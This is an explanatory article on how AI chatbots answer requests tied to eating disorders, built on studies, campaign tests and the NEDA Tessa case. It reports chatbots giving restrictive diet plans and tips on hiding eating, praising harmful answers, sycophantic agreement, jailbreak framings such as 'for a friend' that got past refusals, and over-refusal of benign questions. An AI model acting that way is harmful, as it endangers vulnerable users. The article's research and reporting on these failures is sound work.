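# How AI assistants answer requests for extreme dieting and eating-disorder behaviours

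## Eating disorders and the requests people bring to chatbots

An eating disorder is a mental illness centred on eating, weight or body shape. Some people with eating disorders ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about food, as do many people who are well. A small share of these requests are for things that can injure or kill, such as a diet with far less food than the body needs, help with vomiting in secret, or encouragement to keep starving.

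How an assistant should reply depends on whether its makers want it to do exactly what the message says, serve the user's wishes more broadly, serve the user's good, or follow rules written in advance. For most requests, such as one for a lentil soup recipe, all four lead to the same answer. For requests about extreme dieting they lead to different answers, and some knowledge of eating disorders helps explain why.

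### The disorders

People with anorexia nervosa severely restrict what they eat because of an intense fear of gaining weight or a distorted picture of their own body, according to *Eating Disorders*, a booklet from the US National Institute of Mental Health. They may see themselves as overweight while dangerously underweight. People with bulimia nervosa binge, eating an unusually large amount in a short time while feeling out of control. They then try to prevent weight gain by purging, such as by vomiting or misusing laxatives, or by fasting or exercising to excess. *Sex Differences in Social, Health, and Lifestyle Characteristics Associated With Binge‐Eating Behaviors* reports that the American diagnostic manual's threshold for bulimia is at least one such episode a week for three months. People with binge eating disorder also binge and feel ashamed of it, but they don't regularly try to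 compensate.

The symptoms of different eating disorders overlap. Some people with anorexia also binge and purge, and some people with binge eating disorder diet constantly between binges. Weight is also a poor guide to who is ill. People with bulimia are often of average weight, and NIMH warns that someone who looks healthy can be extremely ill.

Disordered eating, a wider term than eating disorder, covers harmful eating behaviour such as severe restriction or purging, whether or not it meets the criteria for a diagnosis. A student who makes herself vomit a few times during one bad month doesn't meet the criteria for bulimia, but she still faces the physical risks of purging.

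Those risks are physical and can be sudden. Severe restriction wastes muscle, slows the pulse, thins the bones and can damage the heart. Purging drains the body of water and electrolytes, the dissolved salts (especially potassium) that keep the heartbeat regular, so it can endanger even people of normal weight.

### How common they are, and how deadly

*Eating Disorders* (2025), a review in the medical journal JAMA, estimates that between 2% and 5% of people have an eating disorder at some point in their lives. A 2019 systematic review, summarised in *The Nutrient–Skin Connection*, included some rarer disorders and put the figure at 8.4% for women and 2.2% for men.

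Far fewer people are ill at any one time. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders* (GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026) estimated that 3.9 million people worldwide had anorexia and 14.2 million had bulimia in 2023. These figures exclude binge eating disorder, which by most counts is more common than either, so they understate the total number of people with eating disorders. After adjusting for age, the rate of anorexia had risen by 17% since 1990 and the rate of bulimia by 22%. About a fifth of people with anorexia and about a third of those with bulimia were male, more than the popular image of these illnesses suggests.

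The table lists the 2019 lifetime figures, the GBD counts, and death rates from a single study of 5,839 patients reported in the review *Eating disorder outcomes*. A death rate of 1 means the same risk of death as in the general population.

| Disorder | Women affected in their lifetime | Men affected in their lifetime | People ill in 2023 | Death rate relative to the general population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
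| Anorexia nervosa | 1.4% | 0.2% | 3.9 million | 5.4 |
| Bulimia nervosa | 1.9% | 0.6% | 14.2 million | 1.5 |
| Binge eating disorder | 2.8% | 1.0% | no GBD estimate | 1.5 |

Anorexia also stands out for its death rate in larger bodies of evidence. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa*, pooled 22 studies and found that patients died at 5.06 times the rate expected for their age and sex (95% confidence interval 3.47 to 7.38). Suicide accounted for 21% of the deaths and heart problems for 19%. Most of these studies followed patients of specialist clinics, who are probably sicker than the average person with anorexia. *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders* used English general-practice records, which include milder cases, and found a somewhat lower ratio of about 3.5 for anorexia and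 no clear increase for bulimia. The two methods aren't strictly comparable, but three to five times the usual death rate is a fair summary for anorexia.

The GBD collaborators attributed just 237 deaths worldwide to anorexia in 2023. They counted a death only where anorexia was the underlying cause and classified suicides as injuries, so the figure leaves out people with anorexia who died by suicide.

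### An illness that can feel like a goal

Unlike most people with an illness, people with anorexia often don't want to be rid of it. Psychiatrists call a symptom ego-syntonic when the person experiences it as part of themselves and their goals rather than as a symptom.

A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who washes his hands forty times a day generally hates doing it, knows it makes no sense and badly wants to stop. A woman with anorexia who has eaten almost nothing all day may instead feel proud and in control, and regard the people begging her to eat as the problem. NIMH lists a "relentless pursuit of thinness" and denial of how serious a low body weight is among the signs of anorexia.

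Her messages therefore won't necessarily sound distressed. She may write politely, with a clear idea of what she wants, and mean every word. Whether someone in that state has the capacity to make her own decisions about food is a hard question in medicine and law. The pattern isn't universal. People with binge eating disorder are typically ashamed of their binges, and many people with anorexia alternate between wanting to recover and wanting to lose more weight, or want both at once.

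"Pro-ana", short for pro-anorexia, describes content or communities that present anorexia as a goal or a way of life instead of an illness. These communities have grown up around the ego-syntonic side of the illness. They appeared on websites and forums around 2000 and later spread to social media, where they keep coming back under new tags after platforms ban them. Members trade photographs of very thin bodies ("thinspiration"), fast together and encourage each other. Some write about "Ana" as though the illness were a friend or a strict coach. The communities appeal to people who often feel that nobody else understands them, because members offer understanding and company, though the company depends on staying ill.

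Chatbots and image generators can now produce the same material. Shelby Grossman, then a research scholar at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said in Gulf News' *AI is acting 'pro-anorexia' and tech companies aren't stopping it* that generative AI stands out for how quickly and cheaply it produces this content.

### The same words from different people

Requests for very restrictive diets are harder for an assistant to handle because not everyone who makes them has an eating disorder. Doctors also use very-low-calorie diets (about 800 kilocalories a day or less) as a supervised treatment, for example to bring down a patient's weight quickly before an operation.

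The best-known evidence for treatment of this kind comes from DiRECT, the Diabetes Remission Clinical Trial, which Michael Lean, Roy Taylor and colleagues ran through general practices in Scotland and the north-east of England. They recruited about 300 adults who had developed type 2 diabetes within the previous six years. Half continued with ordinary care. The other half stopped their diabetes and blood-pressure drugs on the first day and lived on nutritionally complete formula products for three to five months. These provided roughly 850 kilocalories a day, slightly more than the usual definition of such a diet allows. Nurses or dietitians then gradually reintroduced ordinary food and kept seeing the patients afterwards. After a year, 46% of the diet group were in remission, meaning their blood sugar was below the diabetic range without diabetes drugs, compared with 4% of the group in ordinary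 care.

A middle-aged man who asks a chatbot about eating 800 kilocalories a day may be asking about a diet his doctor suggested last week. But in the trial, which used the diet as a treatment, professionals monitored the patients throughout, partly because people who sharply cut their food intake while still taking their old doses of certain drugs can develop dangerously low blood sugar. The researchers also excluded anyone with a diagnosed eating disorder or a habit of purging, for whom the diet could have meant a relapse.

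Many other people have no medical reason to lose weight and no eating disorder, and just want to be thinner. In a US government health survey covering 2013 to 2016, about half of adults said they had tried to lose weight in the past year, or roughly 490 out of every 1,000. At the top of the JAMA review's range, 50 of those 1,000 adults have an eating disorder at some point in their lives. Even if all 50 were among the 490, they would make up only about a tenth of the people trying to lose weight, and the share who are ill in any given month would be far smaller.

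That calculation applies to ordinary questions about weight loss. People who ask for an 800-kilocalorie diet are surely more likely to be ill, because the request is more extreme, but nobody knows how much more likely. The wording alone doesn't show whether a particular person is ill.

The same answer can also affect two readers very differently. In 2023 a woman named Maxwell tried Tessa, a chatbot that an American eating-disorder charity had put online, and it gave her standard weight-loss advice. She told NPR that such advice "might sound benign to the general listener" but that for someone with an eating disorder, the focus on losing weight fuels the illness (Michigan Public, 2023).

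### What is known about chatbot use

There is little solid data on how people with eating disorders use chatbots, and the closest figures cover young people in general. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), a commentary by one of the researchers behind the survey work it describes, reports that about 1 in 5 young people use AI chatbots for mental health advice, up from about 1 in 8 a year earlier. Eating disorders most often develop in adolescence and young adulthood, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Eating Disorders*. However, the RAND figure covers requests for mental health advice, not diets, and doesn't separate out people with eating disorders.

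Clinicians supply more direct evidence. Psychologists have begun warning parents about children who use a chatbot as a "secret eating disorder coach", a phrase from Eating Recovery Center's *Parents may not know* (2026). Kaitlin Slaven, who works for that American treatment provider, told a Baltimore television station that parents may have no idea this is going on. In December 2026, *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (Chatterjee and Rascoe, 2026) reported on national radio that the advice could make people's eating disorders worse. Such accounts are good evidence that this happens, but they don't show how often, because therapists see the people who have become ill and not those who asked for a diet plan and then ignored it.

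Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* and found little research on eating disorders. One study of young people in Mexico linked more use of generative AI with lower body satisfaction. Another, of 600 students in Pakistan, linked exposure to AI-generated content with lower self-esteem and lower body satisfaction. Neither study shows which came first, and a teenager who already dislikes her body has a reason to ask a chatbot about it. A more informative qualitative study in the same review examined how chatbots answered adolescents' questions about eating, appearance and weight. The answers often relied on social ideals of how a body should look instead of clinical guidance, even when the question pointed to harmful behaviour.

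Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who studies eating disorders and helped develop the chatbot Tessa, told the columnist in Gulf News that people can be very open with chatbots, more so than elsewhere. She thought this could be good or bad, depending on how the chatbot responds. People may also turn to a chatbot because it will fit a meal plan to them, which a web page can't do, and because they can ask without seeing a relative look worried.

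Not all of this use is harmful. *Perceived Barriers and Facilitators of Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Sharp, 2025) discusses a preliminary survey in which clinicians and people with eating-disorder symptoms saw benefits in AI tools for care, but worried about privacy, accuracy and the loss of a human relationship. People who receive a bad plan also don't always follow it. Rebecca Raeside, a public health researcher at the University of Sydney, told Burton, in *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice*, that the young people she works with know the limits of chatbots and often check the output against other sources. That may not hold for a teenager with anorexia, who may be looking for permission more than for information.

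### Four test requests

Four requests are enough to show where the possible aims of an assistant agree and where they part.

1. The bare diet request: an adult asks for an 800-kilocalorie daily plan and says nothing else.
2. The diet request after disclosure: the same request, in the same words, from a user who has already said that they are recovering from anorexia.
3. The purging request: a user asks how to purge without being noticed.
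4. The pro-ana request: a user asks for pro-ana messages to keep them fasting.

A disclosure is a user's explicit statement that they have, or have had, an eating disorder. The two diet requests differ only in whether the user makes a disclosure, so any difference between the right answers must come from what the assistant knows about the person. In practice, people often reveal signs of an eating disorder without disclosing one, and interpreting those signs is a separate skill.

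The purging request is much less likely to have an innocent explanation, because doctors supervise some very-low-calorie diets but don't prescribe secret purging. The secrecy adds to the danger by hiding the purging from people who might otherwise notice and get the person help.

Pro-ana requests pose a different problem because the user wants encouragement to starve rather than dangerous information. A few warm sentences would satisfy the request, and assistants routinely write similar ones for people training for a marathon or quitting smoking.

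### Four targets

A target is what an assistant is trying to satisfy when it chooses an answer.

Under literal compliance, the target is to do what the message says, as worded.

Under stated preference, the target is what the user says they want, including goals they have stated outside the immediate request. Wanting to get well and wanting to be as thin as possible both count as stated preferences if the user mentioned them earlier in the conversation.

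The wellbeing target is what is good for the user, whether or not they ask for it.

The principle-based target is to follow values or rules written in advance, such as those AI companies set for how their models should behave.

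## Answering the request exactly as worded

An assistant that aimed at literal compliance would help with all four test requests. It would write the same 800-kilocalorie plan for the adult who gave no other details and for the user recovering from anorexia, because their requests have the same wording. It would answer the purging request with methods and the pro-ana request with warm messages about fasting. It would use earlier messages only to understand the words of the request, as when a user writes "make it shorter". A stated wish to recover would have no effect, because it doesn't change what "a daily plan" means.

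The large AI companies don't say they want their models to answer requests exactly as worded, but models often do. Their training explains much of this behaviour.

### How a model comes to write the plan

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The collection includes recipes and medical advice, but also slimming columns, calorie-counting forums and pro-ana sites. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, warn that models trained on such text may present harmful habits as ordinary nutritional advice. The columnist in Gulf News blamed the same source for the pro-anorexia images that generators produced in 2023. Most of this text isn't extreme, but everyday diet writing treats eating less as an achievement and some foods as virtuous, and a model trained on huge numbers of such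 pages will tend to do the same.

Developers then train the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it completes tasks instead of just continuing text. A good answer meets the conditions in the request, so a sonnet has fourteen lines and a meal plan stays under the user's calorie limit. This training alone doesn't teach the model to distinguish a sensible limit from a dangerous one.

After that, people (or other models standing in for them) compare pairs of answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. People tend to like being agreed with, so the model learns to go along with the user's assumptions, which researchers call sycophancy. *Fake Friend* (2025), a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online harms, says companies tune their models to give answers that users find agreeable, often ones that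 fit what the user already believes. A user who writes that she is finally being disciplined about food is assuming that eating less is discipline, and an agreeable model will praise her discipline.

Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but whether a model refuses depends heavily on how closely the message resembles its training examples. In tests by Pucci and colleagues using otherwise identical prompts, Meta's Llama model refused 73% of those that mentioned "anorexia", 82% of those that said "anorexia nervosa" and only 41% of those that said "binge eating disorder". A message that contains a calorie figure but no diagnosis may not resemble the training examples at all.

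### A test with 11,712 prompts

Pucci and colleagues built each prompt from a context and a request. In a neutral context, the user mentioned, for example, wanting to "eat clean" or lose weight. In a risky context, the user disclosed an eating disorder, claimed to be a doctor or to have consulted one, or asked on behalf of a friend who was ill.

The requests were also either neutral or risky. In neutral requests, the user asked what to eat today, asked for a one-day meal plan with no calorie limit or a 2,000-calorie limit, or asked whether they could eat an ordinary food. In risky requests, the user asked for a meal plan of no more than 1,000 calories, or asked whether they could eat something inedible such as sand or chalk, which some people with severe eating disorders do.

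The researchers sent every prompt, with no earlier conversation, to three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. All three date from 2024 and have between 7 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which was small even then. The results are good evidence of how instruction-following models can fail, but they tell us little about the much larger assistants that most people use now.

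A program sorted the replies into full answers, partial refusals and full refusals. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of full answers, then the percentage of full refusals. Partial refusals make up the rest.

| Context and request | Example | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral context, neutral request | Wants to eat well, asks what to eat today | 100 / 0 | 87.7 / 5.1 | 100 / 0 |
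| Neutral context, risky request | Wants to eat clean, asks for a plan of at most 1,000 calories | 100 / 0 | 95.1 / 1.9 | 84.5 / 15.5 |
| Risky context, neutral request | Has anorexia, asks whether they can eat butter | 54.1 / 45.9 | 5.2 / 94.4 | 53.5 / 46.5 |
| Risky context, risky request | Friend has bulimia, asks for a plan of at most 1,000 calories | 30.5 / 69.5 | 17.0 / 82.9 | 3.3 / 96.6 |

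The second row, which pairs a neutral context with a risky request, is the closest to the bare diet request. The models complied fully in 84% to 100% of those cases.

That range needs careful reading because 240 of the row's 264 prompts ask about eating sand, chalk and the like. The program counted a plain "no, you shouldn't eat that" as a full answer, so most of this "compliance" could be good advice. The other 24 prompts asked for the 1,000-calorie plan, and the models did no better on them. Every reply from Qwen and Llama named foods from the researchers' word list and gave calorie figures, and 23 of Gemma's 24 replies named such foods. When nobody mentioned an illness, all three models seem to have written the restrictive plan almost every time.

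The last row has the same flaw, but there it makes the models look safer. About six in seven of its prompts concern inedible things such as chalk, so Llama's 97% refusal rate mostly reflects those prompts. The risky plan requests resemble the diet request after disclosure. On these alone, Qwen came close to pure literal compliance, giving food quantities in 99.6% of its replies, while Llama gave them in 19% and Gemma in none.

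Gemma refused nearly everyone who mentioned an eating disorder, including people who asked seemingly harmless questions such as whether they could eat butter. Eating butter could help someone with anorexia, but the clinicians who advised the researchers were not sure that refusing was wrong, because asking for permission to eat can itself become a compulsion that keeps the illness going.

Pucci and colleagues also conclude that Qwen became more compliant when users claimed medical authority, but the paper's own tables imply that these false claims did not increase compliance. Qwen fully answered 94% of the prompts with a false claim, against 48% of those without one. However, the researchers attached the claims only to requests for plans or advice, while most of the other prompts asked for permission to eat something. When only plan and advice requests are compared, the tables imply that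 Qwen answered about 98% of users who simply disclosed an eating disorder.

### What a clinician made of the answers

A clinician who specialises in eating disorders, and is one of the paper's authors, reviewed 268 of the answers and judged 153 (57%) safe. These were all 60 full refusals and 93 of the 208 answers that gave any advice. Pucci and colleagues report that only 44.7% were safe, but their tables show that this figure excludes the refusals.

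When the context was neutral but the request was risky, the clinician judged 15 of 21 answers from each of the three models unsafe. The standard was strict, and an answer could fail for reassuring someone that a food was allowed or for treating weight loss as an obvious good, even if it included a warning. Another clinician might have been more lenient about a sentence on butter and moderation, but would be very unlikely to pass a 1,000-calorie plan for a person with bulimia.

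The program found that, in risky contexts, Qwen fully refused 46% of neutral requests and 70% of risky ones. The clinician's sample contains 45 Qwen answers from those two conditions, and none is a full refusal. The researchers attribute such differences to the small sample, but if the program's figures were right and the sample were random, the chance of drawing 45 answers with no full refusals would be far below one in a trillion.

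A more likely cause is the mix of questions. Across all the prompts, Qwen refused 59% of the permission questions but under 4% of the requests for plans or advice, so a sample with few permission questions would contain few refusals.

The program may also have miscounted refusals. The researchers found it 99.6% accurate, but they checked it on these same 268 answers, which included no refusals from Qwen. When ordinary permission questions followed a disclosure, the program classed more than half of Qwen's replies as full refusals, yet 87% of all Qwen's replies to these questions contained words from the researchers' list about managing fullness. Many replies must therefore fall into both groups, and a real refusal is unlikely to discuss fullness. Qwen's refusal rates in the bottom two rows of the table are probably too high.

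### Warnings on top, plan underneath

A partial refusal includes warnings or hedges but still provides usable content. In one of the paper's examples, a user with anorexia asks for a meal plan. The model's reply begins with sympathy and strong advice to see a specialist, then continues with "That said" and a full day of meals with portions.

Training may explain why an assistant warns against an extreme diet plan and then provides it. If one part of training rewards caution and another rewards finishing the task, a reply that does both will score well on each. But the reader can skip the warning that the plan is extreme, and someone who sees restriction as an accomplishment may take it as a recommendation.

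The program classed only 0.24% of all replies as partial refusals, but it counted only replies that explicitly refused and then changed course. It classed a reply that gave a plan and added "talk to your doctor" as a full answer. Partial refusals are common if replies with such warnings are included. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested chatbots in 2023, 94% of the harmful answers carried a warning.

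Pucci and colleagues also searched the replies for words that might provoke "food noise". Clinicians use this term for persistent, unwanted thoughts about food, which can be distressing and can contribute to an eating disorder. The words fell into eight groups, including calorie figures, quantities, restriction and diet culture. Even when both context and request were neutral, 79% to 87% of replies contained diet-culture words and 74% to 86% contained words about restriction.

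The word lists behind those percentages are very broad. They include "fresh", "natural" and "small", as well as bananas and vegetables, so almost any suggestion for lunch would be counted. Qwen used diet-culture words in 87% of its replies to neutral prompts, yet the clinician judged 22 of 23 such replies safe. The word count is therefore a poor indicator of harm to people who are well.

When both parts of the prompt were risky and Gemma answered anyway, food-noise words fell from about 9% of the text to just over 1%. In Llama's answers, they stayed between 9% and 10%. Llama's safety training had made it refuse more often but hadn't changed how it wrote when it did answer.

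### Campaigners' tests of ChatGPT and its rivals

*AI and Eating Disorders* (2023), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes the best-known early test of commercial products. Researchers gave three chatbots (ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI) 20 prompts based on eating-disorder research and forum posts, and gave three image generators another 20. They then repeated the chatbot prompts with jailbreaks, which are phrases designed to get round a model's safety training.

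| Tool | Harmful answers out of 20 | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4 | 20 |
| Bard | 10 | 8 |
| My AI | 0 | 12 |
| DreamStudio | 11 | not tested |
| Midjourney | 6 | not tested |
| Dall-E | 2 | not tested |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's headline figure of 41% includes jailbreaks. Without them, the chatbots gave harmful answers to 23% of prompts. The jailbreak results suggest that the models behind ChatGPT and My AI could produce harmful answers and would do so once the refusals were bypassed. The researchers also found members of an eating-disorder forum with more than 500,000 users sharing AI-generated meal plans and the keywords they had used to make images of very thin bodies. OpenAI and Snapchat both prohibited promoting eating disorders at the time, so their chatbots' harmful answers violated company policy.

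For the 2025 report, researchers opened ChatGPT accounts as three invented 13-year-olds, one of them a girl fixated on losing weight. The model was GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. It gave the girl a dangerously restrictive diet plan within 20 minutes and advice on hiding her eating from her family within 25. When it refused, the researchers could usually get an answer by saying the question was for a friend or a presentation.

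The researchers then sent each of 60 prompts to the model 20 times. They judged 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) harmful. The rate was highest for eating disorders, at 66%, compared with 50% for drugs and 44% for suicide and self-harm. Some of the prompts were similar to the purging and pro-ana requests. Nearly half of the harmful answers also offered to continue, for instance by writing more material in another style, which goes beyond literal compliance because the user hadn't asked for more.

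The 66% isn't comparable with the 41% from 2023, because the prompts were different and the older figure covers six tools, image generators and jailbreaks. The Center for Countering Digital Hate nevertheless presented the two figures as a sign that ChatGPT hadn't improved. Campaigners also wrote the prompts and graded the responses, but Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the conversations themselves, according to PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). They found that the chatbot typically gave a warning and then a detailed, personalised plan.

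OpenAI responded that it was still working on how ChatGPT identifies such situations, according to The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT’s alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*. In October 2025 the campaigners published a comparison with GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. Futurism, a technology news site, reported harmful content in 63 of GPT-5's 120 answers, against 52 of 120 for GPT-4o. The difference could easily be chance, but it is not evidence that GPT-5 improved. OpenAI objected that the test did not cover changes it had made early that month.

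Later in October, OpenAI described those changes in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. The work focused on recognising distress, but a person with anorexia may show none when calmly asking for a lower calorie target.

### Characters built to say yes

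Character.AI is a service where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. In 2024, reporters from Futurism found characters there dedicated to promoting anorexia. One, described as a weight-loss coach, had held more than 13,900 chats. When the reporters posed as a 16-year-old with a healthy weight, the coach encouraged them towards a dangerously low weight, and another character, called Ana, told them their current weight was too high.

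A general assistant has at least some training to resist pro-anorexia requests, but a user had written encouragement into these characters in advance, so everyone who opened the chat received it. Graphika, a company that studies online communities, found that people with eating disorders were themselves using character chatbots to create "anorexia coaches".

Kendrin Sonneville, a University of Michigan nutrition researcher who studies eating disorder prevention, told Futurism that older kinds of pro-ana content are known to increase disordered eating and worsen body image. Researchers hadn't yet studied the chatbot version much, but she expected its "dose" to be high because the conversation keeps going and adapts to what the person wants to hear.

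Character.AI's terms already banned content that glorified eating disorders. After the reporters sent it a list of characters, the company removed some and left others online. It also promised stricter protections for under-18s and a clearer notice that characters aren't real people. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with characters. Adults, who can also develop anorexia, can still have these chats.

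### The case for doing as asked

After all this, literal compliance can look like a mere defect, something nobody would choose. But there are serious arguments for it.

One argument for answering the request as worded is that adults are entitled to run their own lives, even if they make bad choices. They may drink, climb mountains and go on miserable diets without a software company's permission. An assistant that questions a fat woman's request for a diet is also treating her in a way she has probably put up with from strangers for years.

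Another argument for answering as worded is that the information is already available. Food packets list calories, and anyone who can add can make an 800-kilocalorie plan. If a refusal only sends the user to a search engine, the assistant loses her trust without protecting anyone.

The third argument is that an assistant can't see who is typing or why, and most people who want to lose weight don't have an eating disorder. If it guesses who is ill, it will insult many healthy people, while those who are ill will learn to say that the plan is for a friend. Answering the request as worded is at least predictable. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generator company Stability AI, took a similar view in 2022, saying that people were themselves responsible for using the technology ethically and legally. The Center for Countering Digital Hate quoted him as an example of a company shifting the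 burden onto its users.

Many people who dislike restrictions on chatbots still don't want them to answer every request exactly as worded. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues against age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, partly because they can cut children off from useful tools, but she still wants targeted safeguards against documented harms.

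The arguments for answering exactly as worded are strongest when an adult asks only for a diet plan, because the arithmetic is easy and the motive is unknown. Even then, a literal answer can fail a user who doesn't have an eating disorder. Suppose he takes medication for type 2 diabetes and wants to copy the DiRECT trial at home. A strictly literal answer would give him the plan without mentioning his medication, and his blood sugar could fall dangerously low. A pharmacist would raise this risk unasked, and he would be unlikely to see the warning as a threat to his autonomy.

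**The diet request after disclosure.** The argument about motives now counts against literal compliance, because the user has said she is recovering from anorexia. The assistant doesn't have to guess, and it can comply only by ignoring what she told it. Autonomy doesn't clearly favour compliance either. She wants both to recover and to have the plan, and literal compliance follows whichever wish she expressed last. She could still work out a plan herself, but that is harder than receiving one from something that sounds like a nutritionist, and the difficulty may help a lot when someone is trying not to relapse.

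A request for help with purging leaves little doubt about the motive. The best remaining argument for answering is that the information is already available elsewhere. That is true, but urges pass, and a delay gives them time to. The experts whom Pucci and colleagues consulted suggested that an assistant could use brief pauses or reflective questions to interrupt impulsive requests. If they are right, an instant answer does harm that a slow search might not. Respecting a person's right to make a choice also doesn't oblige anyone else to help with it, even if they can't prevent it.

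The argument from availability barely applies to the pro-ana request, because the user could find old pro-ana posts online but not messages written for her that night that answer each doubt as she raises it. A defender of literal compliance can then appeal only to autonomy, and has to say that an assistant should urge a person to keep starving herself because she asked it to. Some committed libertarians might accept that, but they would also have to accept that the assistant should continue if she wrote back an hour later saying she felt faint and needed another message.

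## The helpline chatbot Tessa, withdrawn in 2023

In May 2023, Tessa gave weight-loss advice to people who had told it about their eating disorders. Tessa was on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the largest American charity for these illnesses. Its designers had written its replies in advance, so they believed it could never give anyone a diet, however the user worded the request.

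### A course delivered by text message

A team led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and the psychiatrist C. Barr Taylor began work on Tessa in 2018 with a grant from NEDA. They based it on Student Bodies, their online course that uses cognitive behavioural therapy to help young women question the ideal of thinness. The course worked better when human moderators encouraged participants, but moderators cost too much for a course meant to reach very large numbers of people. The team hoped a chatbot could supply some of the encouragement.

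In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022), Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues describe turning the course into an introduction and eight short conversations on subjects such as advertising, critical comments, exercise and bingeing. Tessa opened each conversation, asked set questions and sent prewritten replies. It ran on the platform of X2AI, a company now called Cass.

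The researchers wrote the course for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but didn't have one. When a woman's screening answers suggested that she was already ill, they excluded her and told her how to reach NEDA's helpline.

They then ran a randomised trial, published as *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). Of 700 women at high risk, 352 got Tessa and 348 went on a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the Tessa group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.20 after three months and 0.19 after six). This means the average woman with Tessa improved more than about 58% of the women on the waiting list. Overall eating-disorder symptoms also fell more in the Tessa group at three months (d = 0.29), but not at six. Tessa had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or how far the women had taken on the thin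 ideal, one of the two risk factors targeted in the trial.

In the most encouraging result, women given Tessa had about twice the odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder over six months as women on a waiting list (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). It is easy to do better than a waiting list, though, and Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist who sat on NEDA's board, told MDedge, a medical news site, that the design made it hard to know how Tessa compared with other kinds of help. A later review, *Recent Innovations in Eating Disorder Prevention and Early Intervention*, calls the effect on weight and shape concerns significant but small. That seems fair, and a small effect can still be worthwhile when the program costs so little.

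### What the script got wrong

Chan and colleagues also reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 early users to find inappropriate replies from Tessa. Scripted praise was a particular problem. When Tessa asked when users had felt best about their bodies, one said it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa congratulated her on recognising a moment of confidence. Another user, asked to set a small healthy eating goal, wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back.

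The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. The chatbot would then have thanked the second user for thinking about the question, but the researchers admit that this reply still did not address what she had written.

Tessa did use some artificial intelligence at this stage. One component classified a user's comment as positive, negative or unclear and chose a matching reply. It made mistakes, such as answering "No, sorry" with "Great!", but it could only choose replies that a person had already written. The platform also checked for certain keywords. When a user wrote that negative talk about her body was only "hurting myself", Tessa asked whether she was thinking of taking her life, and kept returning to the question until she gave up.

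The team spent no more than 60 hours over six months reading all these transcripts. Chan and colleagues advised reading transcripts regularly even after a chatbot is finished, because any later change could introduce new faults.

### The helpline closes

NEDA put Tessa online in February 2022. Shortly beforehand, Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that NEDA would offer it to people at high risk and to people who screened positive for an eating disorder. The researchers had excluded the second group from the design study.

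NEDA still had a helpline with human staff, which *We Organized Our Nonprofit and Lost Our Jobs* (Harper, 2025) calls its "only direct service arm". Abbie Harper was one of a handful of paid workers there, alongside up to 200 volunteers. KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*, the fullest account of the helpline's last months, reports that nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. Demand had more than doubled during the pandemic, and more of the people contacting it were in crisis. Staff couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited six to 11 days for an answer.

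The workers were burning out. They asked for more staff and better training, and then organised a union. They voted 4–0 in favour on 17 March 2023, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs such elections, certified the result on 27 March, according to the NLRB's *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023). Four days later NEDA told them on a call that it was eliminating their jobs.

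NEDA's managers denied any connection. They said that volunteers weren't trained for crises, that new reporting duties had raised the charity's legal risk and insurance costs, and that week-long waits were unacceptable. Harper (2023), in *A Union Busting Chatbot?*, called the decision retaliation. The waits were real, and a charity could reasonably decide not to run a crisis service with volunteers. But NEDA had had these problems for years before it made the decision, four days after the union was formed. No official body settled the question. The NLRB's *NEDA* (2023) and a second file of the same name record charges against NEDA from April and May, and the board approved the withdrawal of both on 31 May.

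### Maxwell's questions

On 29 May, three days before the helpline was due to end, Sharon Maxwell tried Tessa. She was recovering from anorexia and worked as a consultant in the field. According to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, she asked for healthy eating tips, then whether she could lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder".

Tessa said yes and recommended a moderate daily calorie deficit and a loss of one to two pounds a week, the same advice many doctors and public health leaflets give the general public. It also suggested weekly weighing and measuring body fat with skinfold calipers. Maxwell replied that she had used calipers when she was ill, and Tessa suggested where to buy some, according to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its 'Harmful' Focus on Weight Loss* (2023).

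Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, then gave Tessa a harder test. She said that she had gained a lot of weight and hated her body, and that her therapist had advised her against losing weight because she had an eating disorder. Tessa again recommended a calorie deficit, along with more exercise and a visit to a dietitian or doctor, according to The Daily Dot's *'This robot causes harm'* (2023). This is close to the case where a user discloses an eating disorder and then asks for a diet, but Tessa's target was far less extreme than 800 kilocalories.

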